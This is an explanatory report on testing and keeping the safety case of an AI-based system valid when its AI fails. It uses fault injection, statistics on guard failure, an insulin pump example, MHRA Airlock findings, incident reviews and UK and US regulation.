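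Testing a system with random faults can reveal no hazards even when many hazardous faults exist. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. Over several weeks they injected 5,000 random faults, and none created a safety hazard. They also listed 98,400 faults in which part of the driving software produced its minimum or maximum value. Simulating all of these would have taken 615 days, so they used a statistical model of the car to predict which faults would use up its safety margin. They defined this margin as the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus its stopping distance. In less than four hours, this method selected 561 faults, of which 460 proved hazardous. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

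Jha and colleagues explain that random faults had so little effect because the software recalculates its decisions 60 to 100 times a second and smooths them, so a brief error seldom reaches the wheels. Most driving situations also leave room for a mistake. In one hazardous case, another car had just cut in and reduced the safety margin from 20 metres to 2 when the injected fault increased the throttle. The timing of an injected fault therefore matters as much as its size.

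Mistakes by learned components are also likely to be harder to recover from than faults in this hardware. They tend to persist from one frame to the next, as with the stop-sign detector, so recalculating does not help. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) reports that several kinds of injected fault and attack caused a trained driving agent to make wrong decisions that led to collisions or traffic offences.

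### How much worse counts as "no worse"

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. In the crossing study, wrong distances had no statistically significant effect on collisions, but the result is compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of a collision to almost three times the odds. To claim that a broken AI leaves people no worse off, the makers have to state the largest increase in harm they would accept, called the margin, and use a non-inferiority test to show that the true increase is probably smaller. With a margin of zero, a system exactly as safe as the baseline could not reliably pass, however large the trial.

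If harm is equally common in both groups, the number of patients needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *δ*²,

where *p* is the baseline risk of harm and *δ* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a one-sided 2.5% test, in which a system that is worse by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. The value of *z*₂ is 1.28 for 90% power, which means that a system as safe as the baseline has a 90% chance of passing. With a baseline risk of 1% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, *n* is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 10.5 / 0.000025, or about 8,300 patients in each group.

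That margin is generous, because it would allow harm to rise from 1% to 1.5%. Halving the margin would quadruple the trial's size to about 33,000 patients in each group. If the baseline risk were 0.1% and the margin 0.05 percentage points, each group would need about 84,000 patients.

The makers should choose the margin before they see any results and justify it by how much patients benefit when the AI works. If the AI fails in 1% of cases, and the rate of harm in those cases rises by 0.5 percentage points, one extra patient is harmed in every 20,000 treated. That harm may be small compared with the benefit, but it falls entirely on the patients for whom the AI fails.

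In practice nobody could run this trial, because it would deliberately give 8,300 patients a broken AI. Waiting for natural failures would be ethical but slow. If the AI fails in 1% of cases, the trial would need about 830,000 patients in each group. The AI would also have to run unseen in the comparison group to identify the patients on whom it would have failed.

### Simulation and silent running

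A simulator makes it easy to collect many runs. Nascimento and colleagues ran more than 8,300 crossings in each group on a single laptop. But extra runs only make the estimate more precise for the simulated world, which may differ from the real one.

The self-driving golf cart project described earlier shows how large the gap can be. Bloomfield and colleagues found that their virtual simulator could process only about 57 seconds of data a minute, and that its timing varied between runs, so repeating a test did not reproduce the same conditions. They then put the real cart on rollers in a laboratory, facing a panel with a picture of a car. The perception software often labelled the panel a "bed", probably because of the blank space around the car. It had not done this in the virtual simulation. The project also found that a single false braking signal brought the cart to a complete stop.

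Physical tests can cover part of this gap. The pump's makers could replace the model's chip with one that sends proposals they choose, and measure the insulin a real pump delivers. That would test the timer, the running-total rule and the motor together, though the wearer's body would still be simulated in software.

In silent running, or shadow mode, the AI receives live data from real patients or real traffic, and the system records its output, but nobody acts on it. The makers can see how the AI handles worn sensors and unusual patients without exposing anyone to its mistakes. They can also replay the errors they find in later fault-injection tests, which makes those tests more realistic.

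Silent running leaves out the effect of the AI's own actions. If the model proposes 0.3 units and the pump delivers 0.1, the wearer's glucose does not fall, so the model is never tested on the low glucose that its dose would have caused. Silent running also does not test whether the guard takes over in time or whether wearers and staff trust the AI too much. Somebody still has to judge which recorded proposals would have done harm.

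### When the AI and its guard fail together

Suppose tests show that the AI and its guard each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when at least one of them must act correctly to prevent harm. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001). This figure is very sensitive to shared failures, in which a single cause makes both fail.

| Share of each component's failures that have a common cause | Demands on which both fail |
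|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million |
| 5% | 51 in a million |

In the last row, shared failures account for 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, and coincidence adds about one more. The total is about 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Reducing the guard's other failures hardly helps, because the shared failures would remain even if there were no others.

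Two components can fail together without sharing any part, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and the AI and the guard each fail on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each still fails once in 1,000 demands overall. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the figure for independence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

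P(both fail) = *p*(A) *p*(B) + Cov(*θ*(A), *θ*(B)).

Here *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the components' average failure rates, and *θ*(A) and *θ*(B) are their chances of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both components. Engineers usually don't know its value.

Experiments with ordinary software suggest that separately written programs often fail together much more frequently than they would if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and colleagues report that adding a second, separately written program reduces failures by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. If each program fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair would fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, whereas independent failures would coincide only once in a million.

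Testing cannot feasibly establish that the guard fails independently of the AI. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the AI's failures also defeat the guard, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 genuine AI failures and see the guard stop every one. If the AI fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting those failures would take about 3 million demands, roughly as many as testing the whole system for the one-in-a-million claim. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate independence, although engineers can justify modest confidence in it and look for signs that the failures are linked. They add that engineers keep finding difficult cases however many they consider. Online notes by Rushby at the research institute SRI mention a set of traffic scenarios in which 26 accounted for half of the accidents involving pedestrians, and another 5,287 were needed to account for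 the rest.

### CUBICS and performance by situation

In the example with hard demands, anyone who knew which demands were hard could have calculated the joint failure rate correctly by multiplying the failure rates within each group and then averaging the results. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose estimating a component's performance separately for each situation. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, count successes and failures in each, and update the counts as silent running or further tests provide more data.

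With *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, and no prior reason to favour either, the estimated success rate is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2). An uncertainty score, 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. If the situation is uncertain, the system divides each result between the possible situations, for example 0.8 to one and 0.2 to the other.

Herd and colleagues applied this to an object detector and counted how many of the people in a set of road images it found.

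| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear weather, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.08 |

The detector found five of the 22 people in the foggy images (23%), well below its overall figure of 65.3%. Herd and colleagues treat these images mainly as a gap in the data, which would justify more tests or a ban on driving in fog. But if the 22 people were independent cases, the detector almost certainly performs worse in fog, because one that finds 65% of people there would be very unlikely to find only five.

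The method depends on how engineers define the situations. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, most with little data, and no estimate covers a situation that nobody listed. If the system mistakes clear weather for fog, easy cases inflate the score for fog. Missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian also counts the same as missing one directly in front of the car.

CUBICS could help engineers find common causes of failure if they scored the guard and the AI in the same situations and looked for those in which both do badly. Herd and colleagues have evaluated only single components and leave combinations to future work.

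### A guard that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance problem by asking how likely the guard is to contain any fault that could make it fail, rather than how often it fails. The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The plant's main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so such a claim might be credible, though not certain.

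Let *p*(A) be the probability that the AI fails on a random demand, and *q*(B) the probability that the guard has any relevant fault. Their result is

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ *p*(A) × *q*(B).

The system fails only if the AI and the guard both fail, and a guard without faults never fails. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which a faulty guard fails whenever the AI does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that the AI fails and the guard has a fault.

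Multiplying is valid here because the guard either has a fault or does not, whatever the demand. A hard demand can expose a fault but cannot create one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing one ball from each of two urns, one containing every possible demand and the other containing every guard the team might have built. Neither draw affects the other.

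For the pump, suppose the model makes a dangerous series of proposals on one day in 1,000, and the engineers put the chance of a fault in the running-total rule at one in 100. The bound is 0.001 × 0.01, or one dangerous day in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby then add a term *C* for causes that defeat both components. If *C* is also one in 100,000, the total is about two in 100,000, or one day in 50,000. Their example uses the same three values. They note that UK guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming a *C* no lower than one in 100,000, so beyond a certain point a better AI or guard no longer improves the claim.

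The figure of one in 100 is the chance that the guard is faulty, not the share of dangerous days it misses. If 100 comparable teams each built a guard in the same way, about 99 of the guards would never fail. Every pump of the same model runs the same code, so the whole fleet has either a sound guard or a faulty one. With 10,000 wearers, there is a 99% chance that the rule stops every dangerous series. In the other 1%, on the worst-case assumption, about ten wearers a day would receive a dangerous series. An average of one day in 100,000 does not show the difference between these two cases.

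The result holds only under several conditions:

- The guard must be simple enough for a claim of no faults to be believable, which rules out neural networks and clinicians. If it fails once during the final tests, the claim is lost and the makers have to replace the guard.
- The guard must be able to make the system safe without the AI's help.
- The AI's failure rate must come from tests that resemble real use and judge each result correctly.
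- "No faults" must refer to the harm that matters. The pump's original capping rule could have been perfect code and still failed this condition.
- *C* must include shared parts and shared misunderstandings, such as overlooking the effect of exercise.

Littlewood and Rushby think *q*(B) could credibly be between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for a guard that engineers have analysed thoroughly, but in 2012 they acknowledged that nobody had experience estimating such a probability. Testing may not help much. Zhao and colleagues point out that a long run without failures could mean either that the guard has no faults or that its failure rate is tiny. In the worst case, therefore, even unlimited tests without a failure do not increase confidence that the guard is fault-free.

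They therefore suggest a weaker claim, that the guard's failure rate is below some very small number *ε*. If *q*(B) is now the probability that this claim is false, the bound becomes

*ε*(1 − *q*(B)) + *p*(A) *q*(B).

With *ε* at one in a million, the pump's bound before adding *C* rises only from 10 to about 11 in a million.

The assessors' beliefs about the AI and the guard may also depend on each other. If the AI fails unexpectedly in a test, an assessor might wonder whether the team understood the problem, and trust the guard less too. Littlewood and Rushby use *C* to allow for this dependence. A later method needs no such allowance, but it adds together the doubts about each claim. If engineers are 95% confident that the AI fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that *q*(B) is below one in 10,000, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. They can therefore be at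 least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one in 100 million demands.

The bound covers dangers that the guard fails to stop, but not harm from its needless interventions. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that part of the aircraft's data network had failed. The aircraft really did roll that fast during a series of stalls. The monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Fault-injection tests should therefore include runs in which the AI is working and only the conditions are extreme, and should count any harm the guard causes.

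## Keeping the safety case valid after deployment

Tests with a broken AI show how the system behaved at the time. A safety case can later become false without anyone editing it, because it depends on assumptions about the model, patients, equipment and staff, all of which change.

### How a sound case becomes false

The insulin pump's main safety claim is that, whatever the model proposes, the wearer's glucose will be at most 1 mmol/L lower than it would be at the preset rate. A new version of the model cannot make this claim false by proposing worse doses, but installing it could, if the installation reset the running total of insulin to zero.

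Other changes involve no software. If the wearer loses weight and a unit of insulin then lowers glucose by 2.6 mmol/L instead of 2, the permitted surplus of 0.5 units lowers it by 1.3 mmol/L instead of 1. Sensors from a new batch may read too high and delay the low-glucose pause. Wearers who have come to trust the pump may stop carrying sugar. If no doctor has reviewed the preset rate for two years, it may be wrong, in which case the fallback will deliver the wrong dose and the running-total rule will measure every surplus against the wrong rate.

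A case can also be wrong from the first day of real use. In the AI Airlock, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with manufacturers to see how its rules apply to their AI products. One product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), a guard against manipulated prompts greatly reduced out-of-scope content in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the system. Another guard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. About 39% of real notes showed signs of out-of-scope content without active guards, and 20% did with them.

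Human review can weaken too. TORTUS had a precision of 98.9% in real use, or roughly one error in 90, and workshop participants expected users of such a reliable tool to check it less carefully. Even doctors who still have the skill to spot an error can miss it if they stop looking. The MHRA suggests tracking how long people spend on a review and how much they edit. These signals are ambiguous, because people also edit less when the output improves. Planting known errors in simulated cases is a clearer test of whether reviewers still catch them.

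### From assumptions to indicators

A safety indicator is a number that somebody checks to see whether an assumption still holds. It needs a threshold, which the makers set before release, and an action that a named person takes when the number crosses the threshold. Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that people can tell from a bad reading which claims to re-examine. For the pump, the links might look like this (all its numbers in this section are fictional).

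| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit lowers this wearer's glucose by at most 2 mmol/L | The effect estimated from the wearer's recent data | Above 2 | Reduce the permitted surplus |
| The sensor is accurate | Difference from a monthly finger-prick test | More than 1 mmol/L | Replace the sensor and check its batch |
| The preset rate still suits the wearer | Time since a doctor reviewed it | Six months | The clinic books a review |
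| Wearers respond to low-glucose alarms | Share of alarms with no response in ten minutes | 5% | Retrain wearers or redesign the alarm |
| The pump runs the software that the safety case describes | Version number, reported daily | Any mismatch | Return to the preset rate |

Thresholds are hard to choose because, as MHRA found, a statistically detectable change is not necessarily clinically important. With data from ten thousand pumps, manufacturers could detect a change in average glucose too small to matter. Conversely, a tool for a rare disease may have so few patients that a serious decline goes unnoticed.

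Measured performance also varies by chance. Octopath, a cancer-detection tool in the Airlock, found about 91% of positive cases, but that share varied notably from week to week, which the report attributes to changes in the patients. In a laboratory with 50 positive cases a week, the share would differ from 91% by more than four points in about a third of weeks even if nothing had changed. An alarm threshold of 87% would therefore cause frequent false alarms there.

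### How often the guard intervenes

The pump's safety case assumes that the model makes a dangerous series of proposals on one day in 1,000. Ten thousand wearers produce 70,000 days of use a week, so the running-total rule should stop about 70 dangerous series a week. If the days are independent, the weekly count would exceed 95 by chance only about once a decade. The makers could set 95 as the threshold and, when the count exceeds it, pause any update in progress and compare the counts by model version, sensor batch and clinic.

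A fleet total can hide a problem that affects few people, so each wearer needs a threshold as well. If everyone had the same risk, some wearer in the fleet would have dangerous series on three days in one week by chance only about once in 55 years. A wearer with this pattern should return to the preset rate until somebody finds the cause.

Suppose the weekly count rises from 70 to 210 and nobody is hurt, because the rule has no faults and stops all 210 series. The makers' safety claim multiplied the model's rate of dangerous days by a one-in-100 chance that the rule is faulty, and that product has now tripled, from 10 to 30 dangerous days in a million. The wearers depend on the rule three times as often, but the makers have no more evidence that it works. If the makers wait for injuries before acting, they will learn that the model has got worse only if the rule also fails.

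Whatever caused the rise may also weaken other safeguards. For example, a sensor that reads too high could keep the low-glucose pause from triggering.

A sharp fall in the count also deserves attention, because it may mean that the model has improved or that the rule has stopped working. Engineers can check whether the rule still works by feeding a dangerous series to a pump on a test bench.

### How often the fallback is used

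Suppose wearers have 15 severe lows per 1,000 people a year while the model works and 20 on the preset rate, the same as before the AI was introduced. If pumps spend 5% of their time on the preset rate, the average is 15.25. At 50% it is 17.5. The average never exceeds 20, so frequent use of the fallback still meets the no-increase requirement, but it reduces the AI's benefit. If the makers promised at least four fewer severe lows per 1,000 people a year than before, pumps can spend at most 20% of their time on the fallback. An alert threshold of 10% would give the makers time to act before use reaches that limit.

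The average does not show how long each episode lasts. Five per cent of a year could mean 72 minutes a day or 18 days in a row. If the longest test of the preset rate lasted 12 hours, the safety case has no evidence about longer periods. The pump should therefore also record its longest continuous period on the preset rate, and the clinic should phone the wearer when a period reaches 12 hours.

Very rare use of the preset rate is also a warning, because if a pump has not switched to it for months, there is no recent evidence that it can. The makers could have the pump switch for an hour in the daytime, when the wearer is awake and can respond.

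### Harm while the fallback is in use

This indicator tests the no-increase requirement most directly, but its data accumulate slowly. If 10,000 wearers spend 5% of their time on the preset rate, they accumulate 500 person-years on it each year. At the baseline rate, they would have about 10 severe lows. A threshold of 16 would raise a false alarm about one year in 20. If the preset rate deteriorated and caused 30 severe lows per 1,000 people a year instead of 20, the makers would expect 15 and would reach the threshold in only 43% of years. A clinic with 200 wearers would expect one severe low on the preset rate every five years, so it could learn almost nothing from its own count.

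Makers therefore need to pool data across clinics and add a measure that gives results sooner, such as the share of fallback time with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L. That measure is useful only if it predicts severe lows, which makers would have to check.

They also have to decide when to start counting lows. If they start when the preset rate takes over, they could blame the fallback for a low that began with the model's last doses, and they would miss any low that occurred before the switch. The requirement concerns harm when the AI fails, so the count should start at the failure. It should continue for four hours after the model resumes, because insulin from the fallback is still acting.

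All three indicators miss a wrong dose that stays within the limits and triggers nothing. Clinicians would have to look for such doses in a random sample of ordinary days.

### Updating the model

Each update needs its own evidence, and the size of the technical change is a poor guide to how much evidence is needed. The Airlock project on DeepX AI, a skin cancer tool, explored having clinicians confirm the tool's output less often. That would remove a safeguard even if the model stayed the same. MHRA also describe Numan's weight-loss product, whose features each seemed low-risk but together led workshop participants to see it as a medical device. A team that reviews changes one at a time could miss this combined effect.

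A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer and its assessor agree in advance which updates are allowed. The MHRA says the plan should include the permitted changes, the conditions for making them, evidence from before and after each change, acceptance thresholds, version control, a way to return to the old version, and monitoring.

The NHS drafted a plan for updating Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* gives an example of a change such a plan might cover, which is replacing Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6. The draft plan checks each update with the same measures used in everyday monitoring, such as how often the tool invents or omits content, and blocks any update that misses a threshold. The tests used synthetic data. The MHRA's AI Airlock also confirmed that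 using a language model as a judge is not enough by itself to assure quality.

After an update to the pump's model, engineers have to confirm that the new version cannot bypass the running-total rule or reset its total, and then collect new evidence that it improves glucose control. They could start with a few wearers, but the group must eventually be large enough to reveal a problem. One hundred wearers would produce an average of 0.7 dangerous series in a week, or 2.1 if the new model were three times as bad, and engineers could not reliably distinguish the two rates. With 1,000 wearers over four weeks, the averages would be 28 and 84, which engineers could distinguish.

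Rolling back to an earlier model is safe only if that model works with the current system. An earlier model may make errors on data from a new sensor, for example, so developers should test the rollback before they need it.

### Models from a supplier

Many manufacturers buy their model from another company, which may change it without notice. To detect changes, the manufacturer can ask the model the same set of questions every day and compare the answers. If an update changes 2% of answers, a set of 200 questions has a 98% chance of revealing at least one change. A language model's answers can vary from day to day even without an update, so the manufacturer first has to measure the normal variation.

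The supplier could help by providing a safety case for the model itself, which customers could build into their own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, reported in August that developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, do not make such component safety cases available. To be useful to the maker of a medical device, one would have to state at least:

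- which version it covers, and how a customer can check that this version is running
- which uses and conditions the developer tested, with the number and source of the tests
- how the model is known to fail, how often, and which failures give no warning
- how quickly the model responds, and what the customer receives during an outage
- what protection the customer has to add, such as a dose limit
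- how much notice the developer gives of changes, and how long the old version remains available
- how the developer will tell customers about failures found elsewhere

A customer whose guard makes any output safe doesn't need the supplier's failure rates, but still needs to know what the guard and the AI have in common. Even if they come from different companies, both may use the same underlying language model, so one update could make both fail. The suppliers may be the only ones who know that the model is shared.

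Contracts can solve part of the problem. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments (HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). This would also suit contracts between manufacturers and their model suppliers, although a small device company may have little power to negotiate with a large AI developer.

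### Reviewing incidents

Indicators show that something has changed but often not why. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct cases that went badly without looking for someone to blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, adapt these meetings to clinical AI. Their process covers near-misses as well as harm and has five steps:

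1. Somebody detects an error, a near-miss or an unsafe way of working.
2. Frontline staff record the AI tool, its input and output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or possible harm.
3. The hospital preserves evidence such as logs and the model version, which an update could make impossible to recover.
4. A group that includes clinicians, safety staff and informatics specialists classifies the event.
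5. A named person carries out the corrective action by a deadline, and the group follows it up.

The four parts of the classification are the trigger that exposed the weakness, the mechanism that created the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action. Mui and colleagues applied it to five illustrative cases.

| Case | What the AI got wrong | Main check proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat prescription for methotrexate | It accepted a daily dose from a pill bottle, although the drug should have been weekly | A fixed check on how often the patient takes it |
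| Antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner | It chose one that strengthens warfarin and can cause bleeding | A fixed check for interactions |
| Antibiotic for a child's ear infection | It did not use the child's weight to give a specific dose | A weight-based calculation and a dose-range check |
| Contraceptive containing oestrogen | It ignored an earlier blood clot | A check for conditions that rule out the drug |
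| Surgery on a patient taking long-term steroids | It overlooked the risk that the body could not produce enough of its own steroids | Screening for steroid use before surgery |

Two clinicians classified all five cases independently and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that clinicians at other hospitals would agree, because there were only five cases and the raters' initials match those of two of the framework's authors. Nobody has yet shown that the framework reduces harm, and Mui and colleagues call for trials in other hospitals and with other AI systems.

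Each proposed check guards against a known error, but the next patient may be at risk from a different drug. In all five cases, the AI ignored or misused a fact about the patient. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the safety case relies on the AI to consider such facts, and what protects patients when it does not.

The intake form could also include two questions it now lacks: what care the patient would have received without the AI, and which claim in the safety case the event contradicts. If a pump wearer has a severe low because the sensor read too high, the contradicted claim might be "the low-glucose pause works when the model is wrong". The makers would then have to correct that claim for every wearer, even if only one was hurt.

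### What regulators ask for

British and American regulators increasingly want to oversee AI after approval, but none of their main recent proposals or guidance documents on such oversight requires evidence that people stay safe when the AI fails.

The National Commission, an independent body set up by the MHRA, published 44 recommendations in September 2026. Under one of them, new models would start under close supervision and tight guardrails, and gain fuller authorisation by performing safely in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, public information about the safety of each device, and stronger enforcement powers. HTN reports that it also recommends processes for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for those that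 break the law. Another recommendation would let the MHRA identify which version of a device is in use (Robinson, 2026, in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*).

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but that does not make them law. The recommendations in these accounts mostly concern monitoring, reporting and responsibility. The guardrails for new models come closest to the no-increase requirement because they could limit the harm from a wrong output. However, the accounts mention no test of a device with its AI broken and no baseline for harm.

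Manufacturers in Great Britain already have to monitor their devices after sale. The MHRA acknowledges that the current rules assume changes in performance are distinct events that someone can detect, whereas an AI may change gradually. Draft regulations would give change control plans a legal basis, but only for devices that an independent assessor has to approve, which leaves out the lowest-risk class. The 31 recommendations in the Airlock's report include evidence that human oversight works and arrangements for returning to an earlier version, but not tests with the AI failed. The Airlock's next phase will focus on monitoring and managing devices in use (Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026)).

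Software that only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to review falls outside these rules because, as HTN reports, it is not a medical device under the current framework. The NHS standards may still apply. TORTUS shows how such software can produce content beyond its stated purpose even when nobody has changed the software. England's health safety investigator has begun investigating the use of this technology in hospitals (Taylor (2026), in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*).

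In the United States, a 2022 law allows the FDA to authorise a change control plan together with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the agreed changes without a new application. The FDA's non-binding guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan therefore covers updates that fail their tests, which the manufacturer should not release. It does not require the manufacturer to show what happens to patients when a released update gives a wrong answer. The FDA's separate guidance on closed-loop devices comes closer to addressing this, because it recommends verifying the fallback.

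Regulators could close much of this gap through the change control plans. The plans would require the manufacturer, before each update, to repeat the tests with the AI broken, rehearse the fallback and compare the harm with a baseline from a recorded date. The update could go ahead only if the harm stayed within the limit.
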